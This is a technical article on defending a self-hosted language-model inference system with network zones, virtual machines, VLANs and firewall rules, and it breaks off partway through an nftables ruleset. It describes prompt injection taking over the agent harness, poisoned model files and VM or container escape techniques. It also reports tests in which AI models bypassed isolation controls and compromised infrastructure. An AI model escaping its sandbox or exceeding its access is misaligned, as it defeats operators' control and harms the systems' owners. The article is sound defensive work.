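# Network segmentation for self-hosted AI inference: virtual machines, VLANs and firewalls

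## The parts of a self-hosted inference system and the attacks they face

Self-hosted inference means running a trained language model on hardware that an organisation controls, instead of sending text to an outside provider such as OpenAI or Google. Most organisations do this to keep confidential text on their own premises. Network segmentation means dividing a computer network into pieces and controlling the traffic between them. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes each piece as a network or subnetwork of its own. In a self-hosted system, segmentation separates the model, the program that uses it and the supporting machines from one another, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically gain access to the others.

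Hosting a language model in-house does not by itself prevent data leaks. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), who built a single-server system that runs a language model for patient data at University Hospital Bonn, warn in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* that software flaws, configuration mistakes and tampered components can still cause them. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences and concluded that systems built on language models inherit the threats of common software and add some of their own.

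### One request, from the user to the log

Suppose an employee uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks for the total by region. The request goes first to the harness, the program that sends prompts to the model server, reads the replies and carries out the tool calls in them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the software layer that mediates between a model and its environment. A model alone keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file, so the harness provides both abilities. It assembles a prompt from the employee's question, its own standing instructions and some of the spreadsheet, then sends the prompt to the model server.

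The model server is the machine and software that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in large files and compute its replies. Common model server programs are vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. In this case the first reply is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives it some input, here a short Python script that adds up the columns. The model server does not run the script. The harness checks that its rules allow the call, then passes the script to the tool machine, which exists to run commands and code that the model requests. The output comes back to the harness, which adds it to the prompt and calls the model server again. The second reply is the answer, which the harness shows to the employee. This question took two model calls and one program run, but a harder one may take hundreds.

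Throughout, the machines send records to the log host, a separate machine that stores them. Most of the interesting records come from the harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns the harness the tool calls, the memory and the tracing of every step, and leaves only the reasoning to the model. A mirror is an internal server that holds approved copies of software packages and model files, so the other machines don't need to download anything from the internet. Administrators also need a protected way into the system to repair and update it.

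An attacker would want different things from each of these. The weights of a freely downloadable model are hardly worth stealing, though an attacker might gain a lot by altering them. Theft matters more once an organisation has trained the model further on its own documents, because, as Moia and colleagues note, the model may then reproduce that material in its replies. The model server also holds every current user's prompt in memory. Senges (2026) recalls in *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* that llama.cpp once returned those prompts to anyone who requested the address /slots.

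The harness is probably the richer target, because every document and conversation passes through it and it holds the passwords and keys that its tools need. The tool machine has only the files for the current task, but it is there to run code that nobody has read. An intruder on the log host would want to read its second copy of the prompts and erase the evidence of the break-in. (Nowak and colleagues count prompts, chat histories and server logs among the data that a hospital must now protect; Bonn's data protection officer allowed chats to be kept for at most 30 days.) The mirror has few secrets, but an intruder who controls it can install software on all the other machines. An intruder with an administrator's login can do that and everything else.

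### Lateral movement and the side that starts a connection

Most intruders first compromise a machine other than the one they want, then move from it to others on the same network. This is called lateral movement. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes intruders who explore a network and pass through several machines and accounts to reach their goal. Some install their own remote-access programs, while others use real logins and the operating system's own tools, which are harder to notice.

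An undivided network makes this easy. In CISA's example, a data centre has all its servers in one segment, so any compromised computer in the organisation can potentially reach every one of them. The remedy is to let each server connect only to the servers it needs for its work. Here, the network is divided into zones. A zone is a group of machines under the same network rules, with a firewall between it and every other zone. The firewall permits the connections on a list, called an allowlist, and refuses all others.

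Each entry on that list has a direction, and permission to start a connection mainly endangers the machine that receives it. One machine starts a connection by contacting a numbered port on another, where a program is listening, and data then flow both ways. If the harness may connect to the model server on port 8080 but the model server may not connect to the harness, the firewall still lets the model server's replies through, because they belong to a connection that the harness opened. It drops any new connection from the model server. An intruder on the harness can therefore try every known flaw against port 8080, while an intruder on the model server cannot even test which programs are listening on the harness.

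Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made this a principle for operational technology, the control systems of factories and utilities. Rockwell Automation's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology* summarises the principle as forcing all traffic to be outbound-only, so that every connection starts inside the protected network. That suits a factory, where the main fear is somebody reaching the machinery. An inference system needs limits in both directions, because a model server must accept connections from the harness and also holds confidential prompts. Outbound traffic, meaning the connections that a machine starts towards other zones or the internet, is the obvious way to carry off stolen data.

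Even strict limits on outbound traffic leave a gap, because a server's reply can carry stolen data. For *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran decoy AI servers on the internet for eight weeks. One decoy imitated LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to models. Three sources sent it 601 requests that abused a connection-testing feature to start a program on the server. The program would have searched the machine for passwords and keys, about 80 of them by name, and returned what it found in the answer to the same request. Because it needed no separate outbound connection, a rule against outbound traffic would not have stopped it from returning the data. The decoy ran none of the code, and three sources are too few to show how common the method is. But it would work on any vulnerable server that the attacker is allowed to call.

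### A small installation with six zones

Senges describes a single-server system at the security company Synacktiv. The server has one Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) with 96 GB of memory and runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b under llama.cpp. The weights take up 59 GiB (about 63 GB), and the server produces about 217 tokens (pieces of words) per second. It has no internet access. Staff reach it over SSH, the standard encrypted remote login, through a bastion, which is a guarded machine that every such login must pass through. Synacktiv deliberately left agents, connectors and stored documents out of this first version.

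The example installation keeps that server and model, adds a harness with tools, and replaces Senges's containers with virtual machines. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs VMs on one physical computer, divides the hardware among them and keeps them apart. The GPU server runs a single VM, the model server, which has direct use of the graphics processor (GPU passthrough). A second, ordinary server runs four more VMs: the harness, the tool machine, the mirror and the bastion. The log host is a separate small computer. All these machines share the same switches. VLANs, virtual local networks made by tagging each Ethernet frame with a number, keep the zones apart, and a firewall connects them.

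| Zone | Address range | VLAN | What is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.20.10.0/24 | 10 | Model server (10.20.10.10) |
| Harness | 10.20.20.0/24 | 20 | Harness and its web page (10.20.20.10) |
| Tools | 10.20.30.0/24 | 30 | Tool machine (10.20.30.10) |
| Logs | 10.20.40.0/24 | 40 | Log host (10.20.40.10) |
| Mirror | 10.20.50.0/24 | 50 | Mirror (10.20.50.10) |
| Administration | 10.20.60.0/24 | 60 | Bastion (10.20.60.10) and the control pages of both hypervisors |

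A "/24" is a block of 256 addresses, far more than any of these zones needs. The office network, 10.10.0.0/16, is outside all six zones.

Bonn uses only three zones. The first receives traffic from the hospital network. The second holds the chat page and the model server and has no route to the outside. An optional third has restricted connections to services such as the hospital's login system. This seems enough for a chat service, but if the model can use tools that run code, that code needs its own zone, because code written by a model should not run beside the weights or the chat histories. The log host, the mirror and the bastion also get separate zones, because a break-in at any of them would undo protections elsewhere.

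The table below is the installation's complete allowlist. TCP is the ordinary protocol for connections of this kind.

| May start a connection | To | Port | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | Harness | TCP 443 | Employees open the web page and send requests |
| Two administrators' computers in the office | Administration | TCP 22 | Administrators log in to the bastion by SSH |
| Harness | Model | TCP 8080 | Prompts go to llama.cpp; replies return on the same connection |
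| Harness | Tools | TCP 22 | The harness runs commands by SSH and reads their output |
| Model, harness, tools, mirror, administration | Logs | TCP 6514 | Each machine sends its records, encrypted |
| Model, harness, tools, logs, administration | Mirror | TCP 443 | Machines fetch approved packages; the model server also fetches model files |
| Mirror | Web proxy (10.10.0.8) | TCP 3128 | The mirror downloads new packages and model files from approved sites |
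| Administration | Model, harness, tools, logs, mirror | TCP 22 | Administrators maintain the machines from the bastion |

The last column follows NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which asks operators to decide when, how and where they permit connections, and to write down their reasoning so that others can audit it. Rules tend to stay in place indefinitely when nobody remembers their purpose.

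The model server and the tool machine can start connections only to the log host and the mirror. The table has no row for DNS, the service that translates names such as example.org into network addresses, because nothing in the six zones uses it. The machines reach each other by fixed address, and the mirror passes the names of outside sites to the web proxy, an existing office server that fetches pages for other machines and looks up the names itself. The table also has no row for the office's directory service (such as Microsoft's Active Directory), a central database of users, machines and permissions, because each machine has its own short list of accounts.

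### Five places where an attack can start

**An outsider reaches the model server's port.** The attacker has no login or foothold and can only send requests, but that is often enough. Hammouchi and Lenzini observe that AI serving software tends to assume a trusted network and leave isolation to whoever installs it. The first probes reached their decoys within hours. Ollama accepts calls only from its own machine by default, but the usual Docker setup opens it to every network the machine is on, according to *Ollama in the Wild* (2026). In vLLM, the API key, a secret that callers must present, protects only certain groups of addresses, and vLLM's *Security* page lists others that need no key. A stranger can use these to run the model for free, pause it for everyone or change its weights. In the example, port 8080 answers only to the harness, so this attack requires a mistake such as an overly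 broad firewall rule or a forgotten second network cable.

**Prompt injection can take over the harness.** Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It works because the employee's question and the contents of the spreadsheet reach the model as one stream of text, with nothing reliable to mark which part has authority. The attacker can inject instructions through an uploaded file or a customer's message, without connecting to any of the machines. Gertler and colleagues cite a flaw in a database connection for the code editor Cursor, where text from users travelled the same path as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority. The attacker starts with that authority, which in the example includes running commands on the tool machine. If those commands or another flaw give the attacker control of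 the harness program itself, the attacker can also reach port 8080 on the model server.

The model can also end up in this position with no attacker involved. Gertler and colleagues relay OpenAI's account of internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, in which its models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to others. The tests ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, but they are still a good reason to build the barrier around the harness and its tools as if the model's requests were hostile.

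**A poisoned package or model file arrives.** It comes as an update that somebody approved. Some model files contain instructions that the server executes. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) cites a flaw from that year, CVE-2026-5760, that let a malicious model file run its own code on SGLang. The code was hidden in the chat template, the part of the file that sets out how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. The paper also lists two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows that let attackers run code. Once such code is running, the attacker is already inside, and the damage depends on where the code can connect. Nowak and colleagues therefore counter malicious weights with network isolation and a filter on outbound traffic. In the example, poisoned code on the model server could connect to the log host and the mirror. It could also send the harness false replies,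 including tool calls that the attacker chose.

**Someone steals an administrator's login.** The thief might get it from a fake login page, a reused password or a key left in a configuration file. CISA notes that a management network usually occupies a particularly trusted position, and in the table the bastion can reach port 22 in all five other zones. The firewall would allow the thief's connections just as it allows the administrator's, since both are permitted connections from a permitted address. However, the bastion in the example accepts logins from only two computers, so the thief has to control one of them. Keeping the machines off the office's directory service also helps, because a stolen office password then won't work on them unless an administrator has reused it.

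**An intruder is already elsewhere on the office network.** An employee opens a malicious attachment, and the attacker now controls a laptop in accounting. CISA calls a compromised computer like this the jumping-off point for lateral movement, and it is probably the most common way for an attack to reach a system that has no internet connection. On an undivided network, the laptop could connect directly to the model server, the log host and the hypervisors. In the example network, it can reach only the harness's web page, unless it belongs to an administrator. An intruder who steals the employee's session can still use that page to read the employee's past conversations and give the harness new tasks, and the firewall treats all of this as ordinary traffic to port 443.

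## The virtual machine around the model server

Several of these attacks can end with hostile code running inside the model server program. Even the model's replies are untrusted input that the program has to parse. If nothing isolated the program, an intruder inside it would need only one more flaw, in the operating system, to take over the whole GPU server. The example installation runs the program in a virtual machine. Synacktiv chose containers for the same hardware, for decent reasons.

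### How a hypervisor separates its guests

Engineers call the physical computer the host and each virtual machine on it a guest. On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts, KVM and QEMU. KVM, part of the host's kernel, runs the guests' code on the real processor and manages their memory. QEMU is an ordinary program that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. The host runs one copy of QEMU for each guest.

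The guest's code runs directly on the processor, so most of it is about as fast as on a bare machine. The processor runs it in a special mode that gives the guest's kernel full control of its simulated computer but no control of the host. If the guest tries to do something that would affect the real machine, such as operating a device, the processor pauses the guest and switches to KVM. KVM handles the request or passes it to QEMU, and then the guest continues.

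The processor also translates every memory address twice. The guest's kernel supplies the first translation, from a program's addresses to what the guest treats as physical memory. KVM supplies the second, from that memory to the host's real memory, in a table that the guest cannot change. If the model server's VM gets 112 of the 128 GB in Synacktiv's server, KVM's table for that VM does not include the other 16 GB, where the host's kernel is. The guest therefore has no address that reaches that memory.

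A guest can still influence the host by triggering events that KVM handles, operating the emulated devices, or sending network packets and disk requests that the host has to process. All the escapes described below used one of these routes.

### Giving the VM the graphics processor

An emulated graphics processor (GPU) would be far too slow for a language model, so the VM needs the real one. But a GPU reads and writes main memory without going through the processor and its tables, so an intruder who controlled the GPU could use it to copy the host's memory. The IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) prevents this. It sits between the devices and main memory and checks and translates the addresses that devices use, much as KVM's table does for the guest's own code.

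On a Linux host, GPU passthrough works like this:

1. An administrator turns on the IOMMU in the server's firmware. The host's kernel then sorts the devices into groups. Devices in the same group may be able to reach each other without passing through the IOMMU, so a whole group has to go to one VM. A graphics card's group usually includes its built-in audio device.
2. The host detaches the card from its normal driver and attaches it to vfio-pci, a placeholder driver that only hands devices over to VMs.
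3. QEMU makes the card's control registers appear in the guest's memory, so that the guest can operate the card without a pause at every command.
4. The host locks the VM's memory in place and fills in the IOMMU's table. The card can now reach that VM's memory, and the IOMMU blocks everything else.
5. The guest starts, finds what looks like an ordinary graphics card and loads Nvidia's driver.

The last step matters for security because the Nvidia driver is a lot of code to run with full kernel privileges. Its main kernel module takes up about 16 MB in Senges's listing. With passthrough, all of that code runs in the guest's kernel, so a flaw in the driver can give an intruder control of the guest but not of the host, which has no Nvidia driver loaded.

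With passthrough, only one VM can use the card at a time, and the host can't use the VM's locked memory for anything else. A VM with a passed-through card generally can't move to another host while running, so the model has to stop whenever an administrator patches and restarts the host.

People worry most that a VM will slow the model server down. Senges lists degraded performance among the drawbacks of VMs but gives no measurement. For this workload the loss should be small, because the weights stay in the graphics card's own memory and the hypervisor takes no part in the arithmetic. Any slowdown would mainly affect traffic between the processor and the card, for example while the model loads. An organisation can check this on its own hardware by running llama-bench, the speed test included with llama.cpp, on the bare server and in the VM with the same settings.

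The VM does not separate the model's users from one another. Senges divided the card's memory into four slots of 126,000 tokens so four people can use the model at once without sharing cached text. Only llama.cpp keeps those slots apart, so an intruder who compromises it can read all four.

### What containers share

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host. The kernel gives them their own view of files, users and networks, and limits how much memory and processor time they use. But every container shares the host's kernel, and programs inside make requests to it directly through hundreds of system calls. If one of those calls has a serious flaw, the container's isolation may not protect the host.

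Two kernel flaws of this kind turned up within two months in 2026. In May, AlmaLinux (2026), which publishes a free Linux distribution, patched Dirty Frag, a flaw that let ordinary users gain root, or full control of the system. It urged anyone running container build farms or shared hosts to act that day, because working exploits were already public. In June, AlmaLinux described a flaw in the handling of fragmented IPv6 packets that let an unprivileged user inside a container open a root shell on the host. Among AlmaLinux releases, only version 10 and its preview had the flaw.

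The best argument for the VM is probably that an intruder who breaks into llama.cpp, which runs as an unprivileged user, needs a second flaw to take over the GPU server. If llama.cpp is in a container, one kernel flaw like these is enough. If it is in a VM, the same flaw gives the intruder only the guest's kernel, and getting further takes another flaw in the hypervisor or in something else on the host that handles the guest's requests. Hyunwoo Kim, a researcher who published three KVM escapes in 2026, writes in *Zapscape* that an attacker without root in the guest would have to combine the escape with a flaw such as Dirty Frag.

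Containers that use a GPU also need software to connect them to the host's driver. For Nvidia cards, this is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, parts of which run on the host whenever a container starts. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz have found two serious flaws in it. One, CVE-2024-0132, allowed an attacker who controlled a container image (the files a container starts from) to gain full access to the host. The toolkit checked something and then used it a moment later, and a malicious image could exploit the delay. Nvidia patched the flaw in September 2024. Wiz said that on-premise systems were among those at risk.

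Exploiting CVE-2025-23266 required no such timing. As Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains, the toolkit started a helper program on the host with high privileges, and the helper inherited settings from the container image. One of those settings could make the helper load the attacker's code from the image, which gave the attacker root on the host. On a GPU server shared by several customers, root access exposed every customer's data and models. The build file for the malicious image was three lines long. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that every design should include at least one that is, such as virtualization. Wiz sells security products, but two such flaws in one toolkit within ten months support its case.

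### Virtual machines have failed too

On March 4, 2025, Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three flaws in VMware's hypervisors. CVE-2025-22224 let someone with administrator rights inside a VM run code in the process that manages that VM on the host. CVE-2025-22225 let an attacker go from that process to full control of a host running ESXi, VMware's server product. Attackers were already using the flaws, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-005* (2025), and CISA later reported that ransomware gangs were using CVE-2025-22225, according to the security site BeyondMachines. Rapid7 (2025), a security company, stressed that nobody could exploit the flaws remotely, because an attacker first needed privileged access to a VM. An intruder who gains root on a model server inside a VM has that access.

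Three escapes from KVM virtual machines also became public in 2026. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) described the first publicly known escape from KVM on ARM processors to root on the host. Januscape followed in July and affected KVM on the x86 processors used in most servers, including Synacktiv's. According to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, the flaw had been in the kernel for 16 years and had been demonstrated publicly, but no attacks were known. AlmaLinux released patched kernels for versions 8, 9 and 10. Kim's third escape, Zapscape, affected code in use since July 2020 and let an attacker take over the host and every guest on it.

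Zapscape required root access in the guest and a host that offered nested virtualization, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. A model server doesn't need nested virtualization, so many installations can turn it off. Kim demonstrated the exploit on an emulated AMD computer, not in a real cloud, but writes that adapting it would not be difficult. Kim also expects more KVM flaws and advises operators to set up a host-patching routine they can sustain.

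The most worrying escape of the year went through the host's networking code rather than the hypervisor. In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel offered a million dollars in prizes to anyone who could break out of its sandboxes, which run customers' code in small VMs. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes how a team at pwn.ai, working with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way out within three days. Linux can postpone computing a packet's checksum, which shows whether the packet was damaged in transit. Until then, the packet carries a record of where the kernel should write the result. A guest could set that record so that the kernel overwrote part of the packet's address header after checking it. At first this exposed 32 bytes of the host's memory, and it eventually led to a full escape in the team's own lab.

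Researchers used PwnEscape to read host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes, but they ran code on the host only in lab tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* later reported gaining root on the host from a VM under Firecracker, a small alternative to QEMU. Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* gives the flaw's severity rating as 9.3 out of 10. Reading memory alone would be serious on a host that runs several zones.

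QEMU's emulated devices are another weak point. In *VM guest escape via 9p filesystem exploit*, Nasr showed that root in a guest could break out of a folder shared by the host, read and write any host file the QEMU process could access, and run commands on the host as QEMU's user. The attack took a few seconds. Nasr found the flaw with a tool built on a language model. He also asked QEMU's developers how to handle about a hundred more reports from the tool, most of them less serious and none yet verified.

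The model server in the example installation downloads its 59 GiB of weights from the mirror over the network and keeps them on its own virtual disk. A shared folder would avoid this copy and save some storage, but it would add a device to the VM. The same reasoning favors removing sound cards, USB controllers and any other device that QEMU can emulate but a model server never uses.

VM isolation has failed more often than its reputation suggests. Still, most of these attacks required root in the guest first. Administrators can also turn off several of the features involved, whereas a container can't run without system calls.

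### Synacktiv's case for containers

Senges accepts that a VM with GPU passthrough would probably isolate the model server better than a container. Besides the loss of speed, Senges objects that VMs are hard to orchestrate and tedious to upgrade. This matters more at Synacktiv than in the example, because Synacktiv's server has room for four graphics cards and the company plans to give each project its own card. With VMs, it would have to maintain four guest systems, each with its own kernel and driver.

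Synacktiv runs its containers under unusually strict restrictions. It uses Podman, a container manager that works without root privileges ("rootless"). The llama.cpp process does not run as root inside its container, and on the host it runs under a user ID (101000) with almost no rights. The container has no network access, so requests reach llama.cpp through a socket, a special file on the host. A web server in front of it forwards only requests to approved API routes. AppArmor, a Linux feature, also confines programs to a list of allowed resources and logs refused attempts.

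The graphics driver was harder to confine. Programs use an Nvidia card through device files on the host, and by default every user can read and write them. Each card has a file of its own, such as /dev/nvidia0, and Senges could restrict that to one container's user. But all containers that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its cards, also need two shared files:

- **/dev/nvidiactl** lists the cards and starts work on them. Senges considers it the lesser danger, because it gives no access to the cards' memory.
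- **/dev/nvidia-uvm** manages memory across all the cards in the server. Senges warns that anyone allowed to open it could potentially craft an exploit that reaches other projects' data.

llama.cpp does not normally use the memory feature that nvidia-uvm was made for. CUDA requires it anyway: when Senges blocked the module from loading, CUDA did not start. Synacktiv therefore turned to Vulkan, a graphics and computing standard that works with cards from many makers and doesn't need the file. Its speed came as a surprise to Senges, who had expected CUDA to be far ahead.

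| Test with gpt-oss-120b | CUDA (tokens per second) | Vulkan (tokens per second) | CUDA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 2,048-token prompt | 8,705 | 7,976 | 9.1% |
| Reading an 8,192-token prompt | 8,980 | 8,205 | 9.5% |
| Reading a 32,768-token prompt | 8,275 | 7,643 | 8.3% |
| Reading a 131,072-token prompt | 5,514 | 5,404 | 2.0% |
| Writing 128 tokens | 217.7 | 217.4 | 0.2% |

For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, CUDA is less than a tenth of a second faster than Vulkan. Senges ran the CUDA test directly on the server but the Vulkan test in a container. If anything, this put Vulkan at a disadvantage, so the small difference suggests that the container adds very little overhead. The example installation can keep CUDA despite the shared file, because the VM has one card and nvidia-uvm manages only that one.

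Synacktiv justifies the weaker boundary mainly by the isolated network, and secondly by the driver's open source code, which anyone can audit. The isolated network is a good defense against theft because an intruder who takes over the server has no internet connection for sending out prompts or documents, whichever boundary failed. It also keeps outsiders from calling llama.cpp.

The virtual machine does much less to prevent the break-in. Wiz points out that internet exposure is irrelevant when judging CVE-2025-23266, because the attack arrives inside the container image. Senges's article takes its llama.cpp image from a public registry for simplicity, but recommends an internal registry for production. That helps only if somebody checks the images before adding them, since an internal registry will distribute poisoned images too.

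Synacktiv's use of rootless Podman, rather than its network segmentation, would have protected it fairly well against the two toolkit flaws. Podman connects containers to the card through the Container Device Interface (CDI), and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that the flaw does not affect setups that use CDI. CVE-2025-23266 affected CDI only in toolkit versions before 1.17.5. Even with those versions, rootless Podman would probably have started the helper with an ordinary user's rights, so the attacker would not have become root. Rootless Podman does not give the same protection against a kernel flaw like the one of June 2026, which lets an unprivileged user in a container become root.

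An intruder who escaped the container would also gain network access, because the server has a network connection and the container does not. The intruder could then start testing what the firewall allows. If other projects' cards are in the same server by then, the intruder could also reach their prompts, and no firewall separates two containers on one host. Network isolation does not help prevent leaks between teams, which is what Senges set out to do.

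So the argument holds for Synacktiv's first setup, which had one card, one project and no tools. An intruder in that container already has the weights and the current prompts, so an escape adds fairly little. VMs are the better choice when several teams share one server. They are also better in the example, where a harness acts on the model's replies and an intruder on the model server therefore has more to gain. Senges acknowledges the limits: the shared kernel, the shared nvidiactl file and the Vulkan code, which Synacktiv cannot audit.

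### Zones on the same physical computer

The model server's VM is the only one on its host. The hypervisor is still useful because it lets administrators stop the VM from outside, examine its disk and start a clean copy, even if an intruder becomes root in the guest. On a bare server, an intruder with root could interfere with all of that, and perhaps with the firmware. An escape from the VM to the host would be serious, though, because the host's control page is in the administration zone.

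The second server is a harder case because the harness, the tool machine, the mirror and the bastion all run on it, even though each has its own zone. The firewall rules between them therefore depend on the hypervisor. An intruder who escapes from the tool machine controls the host and can read the memory and disks of the other three VMs without sending any traffic through the firewall.

The four guests share more than the hypervisor. They all send their packets through the host's networking code, which is where PwnEscape was. They also use the same processor, and one guest can sometimes infer small amounts of another's data by timing how fast the shared caches respond. A guest that fills the disk or occupies the processor can slow the others unless the administrator has set limits, and a hardware failure stops all four.

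Zones can reasonably share a host if the machines in them are about equally exposed and valuable. The tool machine and the bastion are the worst pair to put together, because the tool machine runs code that nobody has read and the bastion can reach port 22 on every other machine. The example puts them on one host to save money, and this is the weakest point of the layout. An organisation that can afford one more small computer should use it for the tool machine. Any spare desktop with enough memory would do, because the tool machine needs no graphics card.

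The mirror and the bastion could share a host with less worry, because an intruder on either can already do great damage to the rest. The model server should not share a host with the tool machine, however small the budget. The model server's memory contains every current user's prompt, and the two machines don't need to connect directly because the harness carries everything between them.

Where zones share a host, an administrator can pass a physical network card through to a VM, as with a graphics card. The guest's packets then go straight to the card instead of through the host's networking code, which would close the route that PwnEscape used. Each VM needs its own card, or a share of one that can present itself as several, so this is probably excessive for anything but the tool machine.

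### Confidential virtual machines and the host's owner

An ordinary VM protects the host from its guests, but the host's administrator can still read all of a guest's memory. Confidential VMs are meant for people who don't trust that administrator. The processor uses AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX to encrypt the VM's memory with a key that the host's software can't read. Recent Nvidia cards extend the protection to the data on the GPU.

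NVIDIA's reference architecture, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (2026), is for companies that sell access to secret models. These companies normally keep the weights on their own servers, so customers have to send their data there. The architecture instead puts an encrypted copy of the model on the customer's premises. When the confidential VM starts, it produces evidence of the hardware and software it is running on, a step called attestation. A key-release service checks this evidence and gives the VM the key to the weights only if the evidence matches the approved setup. The VM then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

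The model company keeps exclusive control of its weights and source code, even though the customer owns the machine. The customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go, and what the system may log or keep, and the model company doesn't see the inputs or outputs.

In the example installation, the interests of the model's owner and the host's owner don't conflict, because the weights of gpt-oss-120b are free to download and the organisation runs the hardware itself. A confidential VM would also not protect against an attacker who breaks into llama.cpp through port 8080, because the attacker's code would then be running inside the protected memory. Attestation can confirm that the approved software started, but not that it has no flaws.

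A confidential VM would help an organisation that keeps its server in someone else's data centre, or that wants to protect patients' records from its own system administrators. Encrypted memory should also limit the damage if another guest on the same host escapes, since the intruder would be able to read mostly ciphertext from the confidential VM. The hardware isn't exotic. NVIDIA's example uses the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, and Synacktiv's card is a workstation version of the same model.

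When a company installs a secret model this way, its security staff can't search the VM's memory for an intruder or examine the model company's code. They can still control the VM's connections, so the allowlist becomes more important. It also needs another entry, because the VM has to reach the key-release service before it can load the model. If that service is on the internet, the model zone is no longer fully cut off from the internet.

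## VLANs and the firewall between them

Virtual machines separate the parts of the example inside each server, but all their traffic runs over the same cables and switches. VLANs only sort that traffic into groups. The firewall refuses connections between the groups, though people often credit the VLANs with this.

### The tag in each frame

Computers on a local network exchange data in Ethernet frames. Each frame begins with the hardware addresses of its destination and sender, and the switch uses the destination address to choose which port to send the frame out of. On a switch without VLANs, any machine can send frames to any other.

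VLANs divide a switch's ports into numbered groups. When several groups share a cable, the switch adds an IEEE 802.1Q tag to each frame. The tag is four bytes long and comes right after the sender's address. Its first two bytes hold the value 0x8100, which identifies the frame as tagged. The next three bits give a priority, one bit marks frames to discard first when the network is congested, and the last twelve hold the VLAN number. Twelve bits allow 4,096 numbers, two of which the standard reserves. The tag is not encrypted or signed, so a VLAN's security depends on which ports accept tagged frames.

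An access port belongs to one VLAN and connects to an ordinary machine. The machine sends and receives plain frames, and the switch keeps track of their VLAN. The log host in the example has an access port in VLAN 40, and its operating system needs no VLAN configuration. A trunk port carries several VLANs over one cable, with tags to tell them apart. The firewall and both servers have trunk ports. A trunk usually also has a native VLAN, whose frames cross it without a tag.

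The second server runs four VMs in four VLANs, so its hypervisor needs a virtual switch, a program on the host that does the same job as the physical one. Each VM's virtual network card plugs into an access port on the virtual switch, and the server's real network card is the trunk. When the tool machine sends a frame, the virtual switch tags it with the number 30. Root access inside the tool machine doesn't let an intruder change that number, because the virtual switch runs on the host. On Linux, however, if all the VMs share one bridge (the kernel's virtual switch) and nobody has turned on its VLAN filtering, the bridge passes tags from the guests unchecked. An intruder on the tool machine could then tag frames with the number 60 and send them straight to the bastion.

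*Server Virtualization*, a set of rules from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, limits each VM to one zone. Traffic between zones must leave the server and pass through an external switch and a firewall, even if both VMs are on the same host. The example follows this rule, so each command from the harness to the tool machine goes out through the server's network cable and back in.

That adds little delay, because commands and prompts are small. The biggest transfer is the 63 GB of weights that the model server fetches from the mirror. It takes at least eight minutes through a firewall with 1-gigabit ports and less than one minute with 10-gigabit ports. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) note in *High-Performance Computing Security*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, that large research clusters often place their data transfer machines outside the firewall's path because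 the firewall would slow them down.

### Refusing by default

A switch will not carry a frame from VLAN 20 to VLAN 10, but a router can forward packets between them. The address 10.20.10.10 is outside the harness's own range, so the harness sends the packet to its gateway, a router with one address in VLAN 20 and another in VLAN 10. Without firewall rules, the router would forward it. Six VLANs joined by such a router would reduce broadcast traffic but leave every machine reachable from every other.

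In the example, the firewall is the only router between the zones. Many larger switches can also route, and an administrator who turns this on for two VLANs opens a path around the firewall. The US National Security Agency's *Network Infrastructure Security Guidance* (2022) warns that administrators may need to repeat their access rules on any switch or router that connects internal networks. Leaving routing off on the switches is simpler than repeating the rules.

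The firewall also has to allow replies. The model server's reply travels from the model zone to the harness zone, from port 8080 to whatever port the harness picked for the connection, such as 51544. A stateless firewall, which checks each packet separately, would need a permanent rule accepting anything from the model server's port 8080 to any high-numbered port on the harness. An intruder on the model server could then start new connections to the harness from port 8080, unless the firewall also checked the flags in each packet.

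A stateful firewall keeps a list of open connections, recording the protocol and both machines' addresses and ports for each. It lets a packet through if the packet belongs to a connection on the list. It checks any other packet against the rules and, if they allow it, adds the new connection to the list.

The NSA recommends default deny, which means blocking every connection that isn't on an allowlist, because a single rule then covers even the kinds of connection nobody thought of. It also advises logging at least every packet the firewall blocks.

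### The connection table as nftables rules

The example's firewall is a small Linux computer with a trunk to the switches and a separate cable to the office network. Linux presents each VLAN on the trunk as its own network interface, which the administrator has named after the zone. The rules below are for nftables, the packet filter in the Linux kernel, and follow the rows of the connection table in order. The addresses 10.10.0.21 and 10.10.0.22 belong to the two administrators' computers.

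```
flush ruleset

table inet zones {

  # Packets that pass through the firewall
  chain forward {
    type filter hook forward priority filter; policy drop;

    # Replies, and error messages about open connections
    ct state established,related accept
    ct state invalid log prefix "invalid: " drop

    # Employees open the harness's web page
    iifname "office" ip saddr 10.10.0.0/16 ip daddr 10.20.20.10 tcp dport 443 accept

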